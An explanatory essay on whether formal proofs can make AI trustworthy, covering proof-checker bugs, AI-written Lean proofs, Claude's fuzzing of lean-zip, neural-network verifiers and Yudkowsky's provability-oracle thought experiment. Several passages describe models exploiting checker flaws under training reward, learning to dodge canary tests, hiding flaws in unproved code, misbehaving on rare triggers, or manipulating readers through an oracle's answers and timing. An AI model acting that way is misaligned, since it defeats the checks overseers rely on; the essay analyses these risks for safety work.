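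One could also prove a checker correct. Mario Carneiro is doing this for Lean4Lean, which he is verifying in the same language he wrote it in. He has proved parts of the kernel correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to a Lean community statement reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

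Even when a proof checker has been verified down to the machine code, its users still have to trust some things. CakeML, a project that builds a verified compiler, has produced such checkers, and its *Verified Proof Checking* says users must trust the definitions of the input format and the logic, the mathematical model of the processor and its surroundings, and the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also limits what can be proved about a checker. A consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for the whole logic never accepts a proof of False must assume something beyond that logic.

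### A 17-million-line test

The largest trial of these defences came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

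Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the statement and the proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Checkers also examined the proof as an exported data file that can't run code. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that the checker Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4Lean accepted it too, after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that five files had exceeded.

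People therefore accepted, with good reason, a result whose proof none of them could follow. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Mathlib already contained the statement, and many expert volunteers publicly looked for faults in the proof. A company with a new alignment method might have to write the statement itself, keep the proof secret for commercial reasons, and decide within weeks.

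### Provers that search for flaws

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, considers questions about its bugs legitimate and answers that anyone can write a checker. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he cites OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which passed checkers that community members had built, although mathematicians still dispute whether it answers the original question. With many open checkers, an error should not last long, and the 2026 fixes were fast. But the hour it took to fix the Collatz bug is counted from when it was reported, and the defect that Trail of Bits found had been in every stable version of Lean up to then.

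The harder problem is the pressure that training puts on the checker. GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that when a checker's verdict is the reward, a model that explores enough will find any flaw that helps it pass, and nobody will be notified. If AIs become smarter than people and people rely on formal verification to trust them, the checker becomes "arguably the most high-stakes piece of software that humanity owns".

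GasStationManager suggested planting false statements, called canaries, among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of a canary, the checker has a flaw. But developers who discard every model caught this way may be left with models that avoid canaries. Rute added that a language model may not even try to prove a blatantly false statement, though it might try to prove a subtly false one.

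GasStationManager also tried having other models read the proofs without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the incomplete step in DeepSeek's proof. They also rejected a second DeepSeek proof that the checkers had accepted, so this kind of review can flag possible errors but can't replace the checker.

Rute thought the arms race could be won. He argued that if the only code open to attack is a small, heavily inspected kernel, experts can harden it with other checkers, formal verification and translations into other logics. He conceded that an ingenious exploit of a true kernel bug would remain possible, and the following year several people found one. Bailey pointed out that full rechecking is too slow for a training loop, so developers will probably train the model against a faster, weaker check and keep the rigorous one for final results.

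For a theorem that people have stated in advance, the remaining risk looks small if several current checkers, at least one of them verified, accept an inert export on a separate machine. A mistake in the statement is then more likely than a false proof. No one can quantify the risk from an AI that finds kernel flaws faster than the defenders do, because there is no record of undiscovered bugs. A false proof from such an AI might not look suspicious. The Collatz disproof drew attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem, and the short proof of Fermat's last theorem was obviously absurd, but a false proof that an alignment method works would match what people hoped was true.

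Storing the proof offers some protection even then, because people can check it again whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker. They can also use checkers written after the AI submitted its proof, since it had no chance to study their flaws. This works only if they have put off the steps they can't undo.

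## What has been verified so far, and where did verified systems still fail?

People have been proving properties of working software for decades, long enough to show how much work such proofs take and where they miss faults. Two of the best-known verified programs are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Their developers designed both from the start to be proved correct.

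### Proofs written by people

The core of an operating system controls which parts of memory each program may use, so a fault there can expose everything on the computer. (Programmers also call this core a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) One desired property is that data never flow from a high security level to a low one.

*Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds 2024) outlines a proof of this property that resembles the work on seL4. Engineers label all data with security levels and describe each system operation in logic. They then prove, one operation at a time, that no operation breaks the rule, so if the system starts in a state that satisfies the rule, no sequence of operations can break it. People have to read the rule, the labels and the descriptions of the operations, but they can skip the proof for each operation.

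They also have to decide what the descriptions include, such as what the programs running on the system may do and whether the physical behaviour of the hardware counts. If the model has no clock, for example, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who learns a secret by timing the processor. Despite such limits, seL4 has done well in practice. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it in drone controllers, and a team that tried to break into an unmanned helicopter running it failed.

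Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that verifies software for clients such as Amazon's cloud business, reports in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) that experienced engineers needed about nine person-months to verify two encryption-related algorithms in one of Amazon's libraries. Unlike seL4 and CompCert, the code already existed, and Galois could hardly change it. Programmers had spent years making it faster, and each optimisation required a small theorem that the fast version does the same as the slow one. Software proved many of these theorems automatically, but a few difficult ones took most of the effort.

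The specification for this kind of work is the unoptimised algorithm, written in a language that engineers with some mathematics can audit. They read this simple version and rely on the proof that the complicated one matches it. Galois also proved that the code never crashes or misuses memory. The specification for this takes hardly any reading, because the property is the same for every C program.

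The work doesn't end with the first proof, because programmers keep changing the code. Galois therefore runs its proofs automatically after every change, usually with a time limit of under an hour. If a proof blocks a release without good reason, the programmers are likely to switch it off.

These costs kept the field small. In 2024 Dodds guessed, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in American industry worked mainly on proofs. Companies paid for proofs only where a fault would be disastrous and the verified part was small.

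### Faults outside the proof

Dodds warns that formally verified systems may still contain bugs. Engineers usually verify one component, but not the libraries it calls or the programs that call it. The proof may also assume that the compiler is correct, that nobody has tampered with the supply chain, or that every input has a certain size.

He considers the points where verified code meets unverified code the riskiest part of a proof. If a proof assumes that an input is positive and another program passes in a negative number, the proof is still valid but guarantees nothing. Galois audits these assumptions and tests them against the real system where it can.

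In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs to find wrong translations. They found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert that optimise a program, but they did find some in the unverified front end, which reads the source text. The comparison comes from kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post about a verified program written by AI.

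### The lean-zip case

The program lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems, which takes only a few lines, says that decompressing compressed data gives back the original for any data smaller than 1024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and at any compression level.

The theorem is easy to read, but readers may overestimate what it guarantees. A program that "compresses" data by leaving it unchanged would satisfy it, so a reader also needs lean-zip's other theorems, which concern the compression format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't cover a file crafted by an attacker.

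kirancodes.me's author set Claude to attack the program. The main method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. The author first removed the theorems, the specifications and the documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. The author also removed the links to the ordinary C version of zlib, so that only the Lean code remained. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, covering the compressor and five ways of unpacking files. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. In total the program ran about 106 million times, and four inputs crashed it. Behind the crashes were two faults:

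- A fault in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file includes a number for the size of its compressed contents. The reader believed this number without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program ask for more memory than the computer had, and it crashed. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first. The agents had proved nothing about the archive reader.

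- A fault in the Lean runtime, the C++ software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. If a file claims a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read a vastly larger amount into them, which can overwrite other data in memory. The fault was in every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

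Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code. Without knowing that the code had been verified, it called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. This is good evidence about the program but weaker evidence about the value of its theorems, because the tools mainly tested for crashes and memory errors. Claude attributed their absence to Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors even in programs without theorems.

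Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that the post's title was misleading because nobody had found a bug in the proved code. The fault was in Lean's runtime, they noted, and not in the kernel that checks proofs, so the theorems still held. The post's author replied that someone who loses their money to a hacked program will not care which layer had the fault. The commenters' point is enough for a mathematician who needs the theorem to be true, but someone who relies on the program needs all of it to work. Runtime bugs can also affect proofs, as September's memory-counter bug showed.

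Another commenter pointed out that every alternative to verification has the same gaps and many more. That is a fair defence of lean-zip, which probably has far fewer faults than an ordinary compression program. It is less reassuring if the program's author might be hostile, because a hostile author could deliberately put faults in the unproved parts, which the proof checker does not cover.

### AI takes over the proofs

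The agents in the lean-zip case had little trouble with the proofs, which is a recent improvement. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark, models solved most of the Dafny tasks but only about a quarter of the Lean tasks.

Part of the difference between the languages comes from how much of the proof they automate. Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to a solver, a program that answers questions written in a simple logical language. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that solvers are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day in the security controls of its storage service. Proof assistants such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but the user must supply much more of the argument. The computer scientist Nick Benton wrote in 2006 that he had "rarely felt as stupid and frustrated" as in his first weeks with Coq, another proof assistant.

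In August 2026 Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on a Lean proof since 2024 and expected to need years. Anthropic reports that the proof is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and that it took about six billion tokens (the word fragments a language model produces). Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s.

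Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform developed by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) and their colleagues. The platform keeps a tree of statements, with the theorem at the top and, below each statement, the simpler ones its proof uses. An agent can therefore prove any open statement while others work elsewhere in the tree.

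Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line top-level statement. They sometimes commented on which part to do next, but the agents wrote all the other statements and proofs. Some of the agents' statements were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

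Mistakes like this waste time but can't make the final theorem false. If an agent writes a false lemma, nobody can prove it, and the proofs that rely on it stay incomplete. So people had to read only the statement of the final theorem, which is about whole numbers, addition and powers, and not the 29,510 other theorems in the tree.

Splitting the work introduced a weakness. Prove2Me checked each proof separately, assuming the statements below it were true, so this check alone would let two statements pass by each assuming the other. When the platform marked the theorem as proved on 17 August, Claude told the team that the result still needed an independent recheck. The recheck recompiled the whole tree from its source files. It checked that each proof matched its statement, that it used only Lean's three standard axioms and the statements below it, and that the tree had no loops. The tree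 passed about a day later.

Smaller formalisation projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Other companies have had similar success. Lean publishes a leaderboard of difficult problems, and by late November the leading system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 of them. Many are famous theorems with very short statements. One is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The Lean statement that any such set has dimension 3 takes one line, but it relies on the benchmark's own definition of such a set, which a reader also has to check.

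### What outsiders have checked

For Fermat's last theorem, outsiders can check almost everything. The proof is public, Comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's, and nanoda accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community project to formalise the theorem, reviewed the proof and said it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. For comparison, a reviewer of Wiles's original proof found a serious gap two months into the review, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

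New results are harder to judge because there is no accepted proof to compare them with. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems, written in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

By August OpenAI was also publishing formal proofs, releasing Lean files with its announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to the model, while OpenAI's staff helped write the papers and formalise the proofs.

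Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean, and concluded that every step was verified. But this check doesn't catch an added axiom or an altered statement, and OpenAI's own staff had helped with the formalisation.

The Lean files also don't show how often the model fails. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but didn't reveal how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

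OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows how much can depend on reading a theorem's statement. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of its Lean files, says that for a fluid of any positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. In the version for unbounded space, the result covers only solutions whose energy stays bounded. Because the theorem allows an outside force, it does not settle whether a fluid can break down without one, and checking the proof with more programs would not change that.

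The Lean Kernel Arena includes a test called "navier-stokes-euler", apparently made from these files. Of the 36 checkers listed in late November, 27 accepted the proof, eight couldn't finish it or declined to try, and one, Lean4Lean, rejected it. The rejection probably doesn't indicate a flaw in the proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that Lean4Lean expects certain basic definitions to look exactly as they do in one version of Lean. Lean4Lean also rejected six other proofs that the Arena considers valid. The 27 acceptances aren't all independent, because several of the checkers are variants of one another.

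### Is finding the proof still the hard part?

In December 2024 Dodds predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, but thought that good specifications and world models were much further off. The results of 2026 support his prediction about proofs, at least for some kinds of statement.

Finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle for known theorems whose definitions are already in a library, such as Fermat's last theorem. This is increasingly true for software with a clear specification too. AI agents proved the correctness of lean-zip and of parts of Signal's existing encryption code, which people had written without such a proof in mind.

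Finding a proof can still be the main obstacle when nobody knows whether the statement is true. A failed search may mean that the statement is false, that the proof is too hard to find or that no proof exists, and a checker can't tell these apart. New alignment theorems may well present this problem. Companies publish their successes and rarely count their failures, so it is hard to estimate the success rate on open problems from their announcements.

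For most software, however, the problem comes earlier, because nobody has an exact statement to prove. Dodds observes that the great successes of verification are all unusually easy to specify, such as encryption algorithms, compilers and operating systems. Their specifications are mathematically clean, they rarely change, and users agree on them. Even so, it took several person-years of building, testing and discussion to produce Cerberus, an accurate model of the C language.

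Dodds arranges systems in order of difficulty:

1. An encryption algorithm
2. An operating system
3. A document format
4. A system that controls physical machinery, such as a nuclear reactor
5. A web browser
6. An AI tool for synthesising chemicals
7. A general conversational AI

In 2024, industry had examples of only the first two. Galois had tried the third with the PDF document format. Its engineers wrote a formal definition, tested it on millions of cases and worked closely with the PDF Association. The definition did not match what real PDF readers do, and the engineers could not use it to determine which readers were wrong. They had no theorem to prove because PDF's users had never fully agreed on what a PDF file is.

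## Can anything useful be proved about a trained neural network?

Engineers can verify encryption code by comparing it with an exact definition of what it should compute. Developers usually train a neural network because they have no such definition. For example, nobody has written down exact rules for telling a stop sign from a billboard. Researchers have therefore looked for properties they can state without those rules. The most common is local robustness, as in the earlier theorem that small changes to a photograph don't alter its label.

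### Bound propagation

Testing can't prove local robustness because there are too many inputs to try. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, consists of 3,072 numbers. If every number may stay the same or move one step up or down, a single photograph has more than 10^1465 versions. A verifier instead uses bound propagation, which starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain every value a neuron could produce.

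Take a network with one input x, two neurons A and B, and one output y. It reports a stop sign when y is positive.

- A = max(0, x + 1)
- B = max(0, x)
- y = A − B + 0.5

Suppose someone wants to prove that y is positive for every x between −1 and 1. Over that range, A lies between 0 and 2, and B lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The calculation combined A = 0, which occurs only when x is −1, with B = 1, which occurs only when x is 1.

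A verifier can fix this by splitting the range of x in two. For x between −1 and 0, B is always 0, so y is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, A is at least 1 and B is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

It can also track how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, B never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. This takes a single pass without splitting.

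The best verifiers combine straight-line approximations of neurons with splitting the problem into cases. The approximations get worse as networks get deeper, so the verifier has to split more often. Each split can double the number of cases, so fifty splits could produce about 10^15.

### What the latest verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of thirteen tools. For each problem, a tool is given a network and a property, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

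The problems vary widely. In this table, parameters are the numbers that training sets, mostly weights:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Turn advice is acceptable across ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 false |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 proved |
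| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a one-step change to every pixel value | 123 of 200 proved |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 418 proved, 662 false |
| Drone controller | 275 | Drone stays stable throughout a region of states | 68 proved, 12 false |

Some of these results are useful. An engineer would want to know that a collision-warning network gives bad advice in 47 cases, and a drone's stability matters more than the label on a photograph. But the drone proof relies on a second small neural network that stands in for the drone's physics. The proofs about sentence filters apply only to the 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence, so they don't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the region that was checked.

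GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition. It is more than two million times larger than the competition's transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their designers limited them to two or three layers so that they could be verified, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales up to GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to show that the model's prediction of the next word fragment stays the same when the numbers that encode the input change very slightly. It succeeded for 40% of the samples at one setting. However, the result is good evidence rather than a proof, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose because it eliminated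 the wrong answers in their experiments.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but makes it less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers labels 57% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answer on only 35%. Even on networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

The verifiers don't meet the de Bruijn criterion. When one reports that a property holds, it doesn't have to supply a proof that a small program could check, though the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. For now, users have to trust the whole tool. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,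 so anyone who relies on it is trusting a large program written mostly by an AI.

A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. Its answers may have been right, but the designers had already removed the photographs for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

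### Compact proofs

Local robustness concerns one small region of inputs at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove how accurate a transformer is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, the part that determines how much each input counts. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

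There are only 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The same method is infeasible for language models. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments allows about 6 × 10^18 texts of just four fragments.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weight. The largest number therefore dominates, and the order of the inputs hardly matters. Using this and the known structure of the network, the researchers showed that they needed to check only simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, and could assume the worst order for each.

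Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind. The other is a record of running that program on a particular network. The researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in the run, and compared 102 strategies. Here are some of them:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
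| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantee weakens quickly as proofs get shorter still because, as in the two-neuron example, a program that finds the worst case for each part separately may combine values that never occur together. The trick in the third row reduces this error by separating out the portion of one part that varies most.

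Among proofs of the same length, those based on more accurate explanations of the network gave tighter guarantees. The shortest proofs treat the attention head as if it responded only to the size of each number, and their guarantees were tighter for networks where this was closer to true.

The researchers had studied only a toy task on a one-layer network, and they were cautious about scaling up because they found a problem that gets worse with size. An explanation leaves out many small, apparently random effects, and if nobody knows how these combine, a proof has to allow for the worst combination. When the researchers simplified each of three matrices inside the attention head separately, the errors were small. But the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation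 of why such errors don't build up.

### What the short proofs required

These results complicate the proposal to replace understanding with proof. The proof that needed no understanding of the network was far too long for the same approach to work on a larger one, and every much shorter proof relied on knowing how the network works.

However, only the writer of the proof needs that knowledge, not the reader of the theorem, and the writer could be an AI. *Compact proofs* might even help people judge an AI's account of a network they don't understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations from any source. Someone turns the explanation into a program that computes a guarantee, and a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. A misleading explanation could weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

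The guarantee still has to cover the behavior that matters. A network proved right on 95% of inputs may do anything on the other 5%, so one that had learned to misbehave only rarely could easily pass.

### Attempts to scale up

People wrote the first compact proofs by hand, and had to study each network to do it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure that would automate this by turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. A crosscoder is a simpler network that describes another network's activity across many layers as a combination of features, many of which people can interpret.

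The procedure works in principle, but it doesn't yet give useful guarantees for a whole network. The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for single layers, but the bounds for the full model were vacuous (too weak to rule anything out). Each layer can magnify the error from the layer before and adds its own. If every layer can triple an error, ten layers can multiply it by 59,049.

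The researchers did find that they could train crosscoders to rely mostly on one feature at each neuron, which reduces one source of error. They also cite a more encouraging result by Wu and colleagues, who studied networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra. Wu and colleagues used a more detailed explanation to get a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

### Size and cost

One objection to this line of work is that a theorem about a particular network has to include the network. At one byte per parameter, just stating a theorem about GPT-3 would take 175 gigabytes.

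The size of a theorem that includes a network's weights is a problem more for the proof checker than for the reader, who doesn't have to read them. That size isn't prohibitive in itself, since a computer also goes through the weights when it runs the model. Perhaps a much smaller network could do the same job, which could make the theorem shorter. The proof is the greater difficulty, because it has to account for how all the weights interact on more inputs than anyone can list.

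Some specialists in formal methods regard *Compact Proofs* as close to a negative result, and proofs about trained networks as a dead end. Their main concern is that even the shortest proofs took a lot of computation for such a simple task, and a modern language model is far more complicated. They would rather verify the ordinary software around an AI, such as the programs meant to contain it.

The evidence so far supports them, although the amount of computation may not be the main obstacle. The computation in the shortest proofs grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion token pairs, which a modern computer can handle. Loose guarantees are harder to fix with more computing power, and the guarantees were already very loose for a model with one layer.

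### Extracting the knowledge into code

Tegmark and Omohundro accept much of this objection. They think the inner workings of language models are far too messy to verify easily, and expect that powerful systems deployed with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would still discover the algorithms, and an AI would turn those algorithms into verified code, sometimes by first working out how a network does its task.

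Tegmark compares this to asking an expert to write down a new method they found for flying a rocket to the space station, instead of putting them at the controls. Cats can't write down what they know, while people can put a modest share of their knowledge into code. He conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, so a very capable AI could put much of what it knows into code.

The task in *Compact Proofs*, finding the largest of four numbers, suits this approach well because its specification is short. The output must be one of the inputs, and no input may be larger. A one-line program always gets this right, while the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

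Recognising a stop sign is harder to transfer into code, because there is no specification for the code to meet. One could require the code to agree with the network, but proving that would again take a proof about the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that trained translation systems and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Tegmark's conjecture may be true, but he offers no experiment to support it. People using the code would also lose whatever the AI couldn't export.

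A developer who needs the whole network can leave it unverified and check each of its outputs, as in the gatekeeper design.

### Heuristic arguments

Another response is to accept something weaker than proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, pursues this approach through heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

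Suppose a hundred small errors each push a network's output up or down by 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the directions are unrelated, the total will usually be within 20 of zero, so a heuristic argument could give a useful estimate where a proof gives none.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. They might be unrelated on ordinary inputs, but a rare trigger might push all hundred errors the same way. People worried about deception most need to rule out this case.

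A heuristic argument also lacks the protection that a proof gives against an untrustworthy author. A valid proof stays valid whatever else people learn, but a heuristic estimate can change when someone points out a connection between two errors. An AI trying to get its network to pass could leave that connection out, and a proof checker would have no invalid step to reject.

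## Is there a theorem whose proof would show that an AI is safe?

Even if an AI could prove any theorem that has a proof, and the checkers had no bugs, people would still have to tell it what to prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of AI alignment, explored this situation in a thought experiment called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and an oracle here is an AI that only answers questions.

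### The provability oracle

In the thought experiment, Alice thinks that an oracle would be much safer than an AI that acts in the world, while Bob keeps finding ways that an oracle far cleverer than people could do harm through its answers. When Alice seals the oracle in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, Bob replies that it could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. When she limits each answer to a few bits, he points out that the time it takes to answer also carries information. Even asking it to choose between two policies for dealing with dangerous AI is risky, because it could choose the one that helps a hostile AI later.

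Alice's last design closes nearly all of these routes. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof that only a checker reads. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite. The AI can't choose the theorem or get a false one accepted, so the most it can do is withhold a proof.

Bob agrees that this system might be safe, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says MIRI almost never knows exactly which theorem it wants. Most of its work is thinking up theorems, so a perfect prover would have advanced its field by perhaps a month.

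Alice then proposes that the AI suggest the theorems too, along with outlines of how to build a safe AI. Bob objects that this again gives the AI a wide channel, through which it could pass people a design with a hidden flaw.

His objection also applies to AI-made alignment solutions, because people who want to use a method need the method itself, not just a 1 from a checker. If many methods satisfy the theorem, the AI decides which one people get, and a hostile AI would pick the most harmful of them. The sorting specification left little room for this because it allowed only one output for each input.

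### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky doesn't think theorem proving is the main obstacle. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him from a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, where he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. In that case, he said, he would drop other lines of research and try to build the prover. It might find the proof by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns and searching deeply, without the kind of goals that make an AI dangerous.

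Someone later asked him why alignment couldn't be a theorem of this sort. He answered that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be much closer to survival than they are. He asked how anyone would state, for example, that an AI will invent the technology to make two strawberries identical down to their cells and put them on a plate without destroying the world. He thought someone who could state that theorem would already have done far more work than aligning an AI requires.

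Another reply in the same discussion explained why. It treated an AI as a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. A function that always returns the best action is easy to specify, since it can compare them all. One that returns a good action with limited computing power is harder to find, and a theorem about it would still hold only if the description is correct. Someone would have to supply a usable description of the world, work out what each action leads to, and judge how good the results are. Anyone who could do all that could probably build an aligned AI directly and would hardly need the theorem prover.

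Yudkowsky thus claims that by the time people can write the theorem down, they will have done most of the work they wanted the AI to do for them. Some hard problems are easy to state, however. Fermat stated his last theorem in one line in 1637, and the proof took more than 350 years. The main point of dispute is whether alignment could have such a short statement. Yudkowsky doesn't regard alignment as impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

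### What people would ask a prover

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes 20 requests. They include an encryption scheme that quantum computers can't break, an image generator that provably never reproduces a picture from its training data, and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". The list also includes a program whose effects are limited in space and time, such as a tiny robot that turns some matter into diamond but not all of it.

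The list assumes an oracle that accepts a loosely worded problem and writes the formal statement itself. Commenters objected that writing the formal statement is the difficult part, and that a theorem prover normally receives a statement someone has already formalised. Some requests on the list are easy to formalise. The Collatz conjecture takes one line, and "never reproduces a training picture" needs little more than a measure of how alike two pictures are. But these requests have the least to do with alignment. The author defended the list as an answer to the claim that provers wouldn't help at all, and estimated that only two or three of the requests would be practical with the systems people will build before AI becomes superhuman.

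*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a less direct plan that needs no theorem about safety. It would use the prover to make at least $100 billion, for example in finance or materials science, and spend the money on an international body that finds and stops dangerous AI research. One commenter replied that this is really two plans, and that persuading a billionaire or a government to pay would be easier than earning the money.

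Tegmark and Omohundro set aside the theorem that an AI is safe and begin with smaller ones whose statements are fairly clear. Their targets include the login program ssh, the Ethereum blockchain, the protocols that keep messages private and the controls of critical infrastructure. They note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A proof about a login program doesn't show that any AI is safe, but it closes one route by which an AI, or someone who stole one, could do damage.

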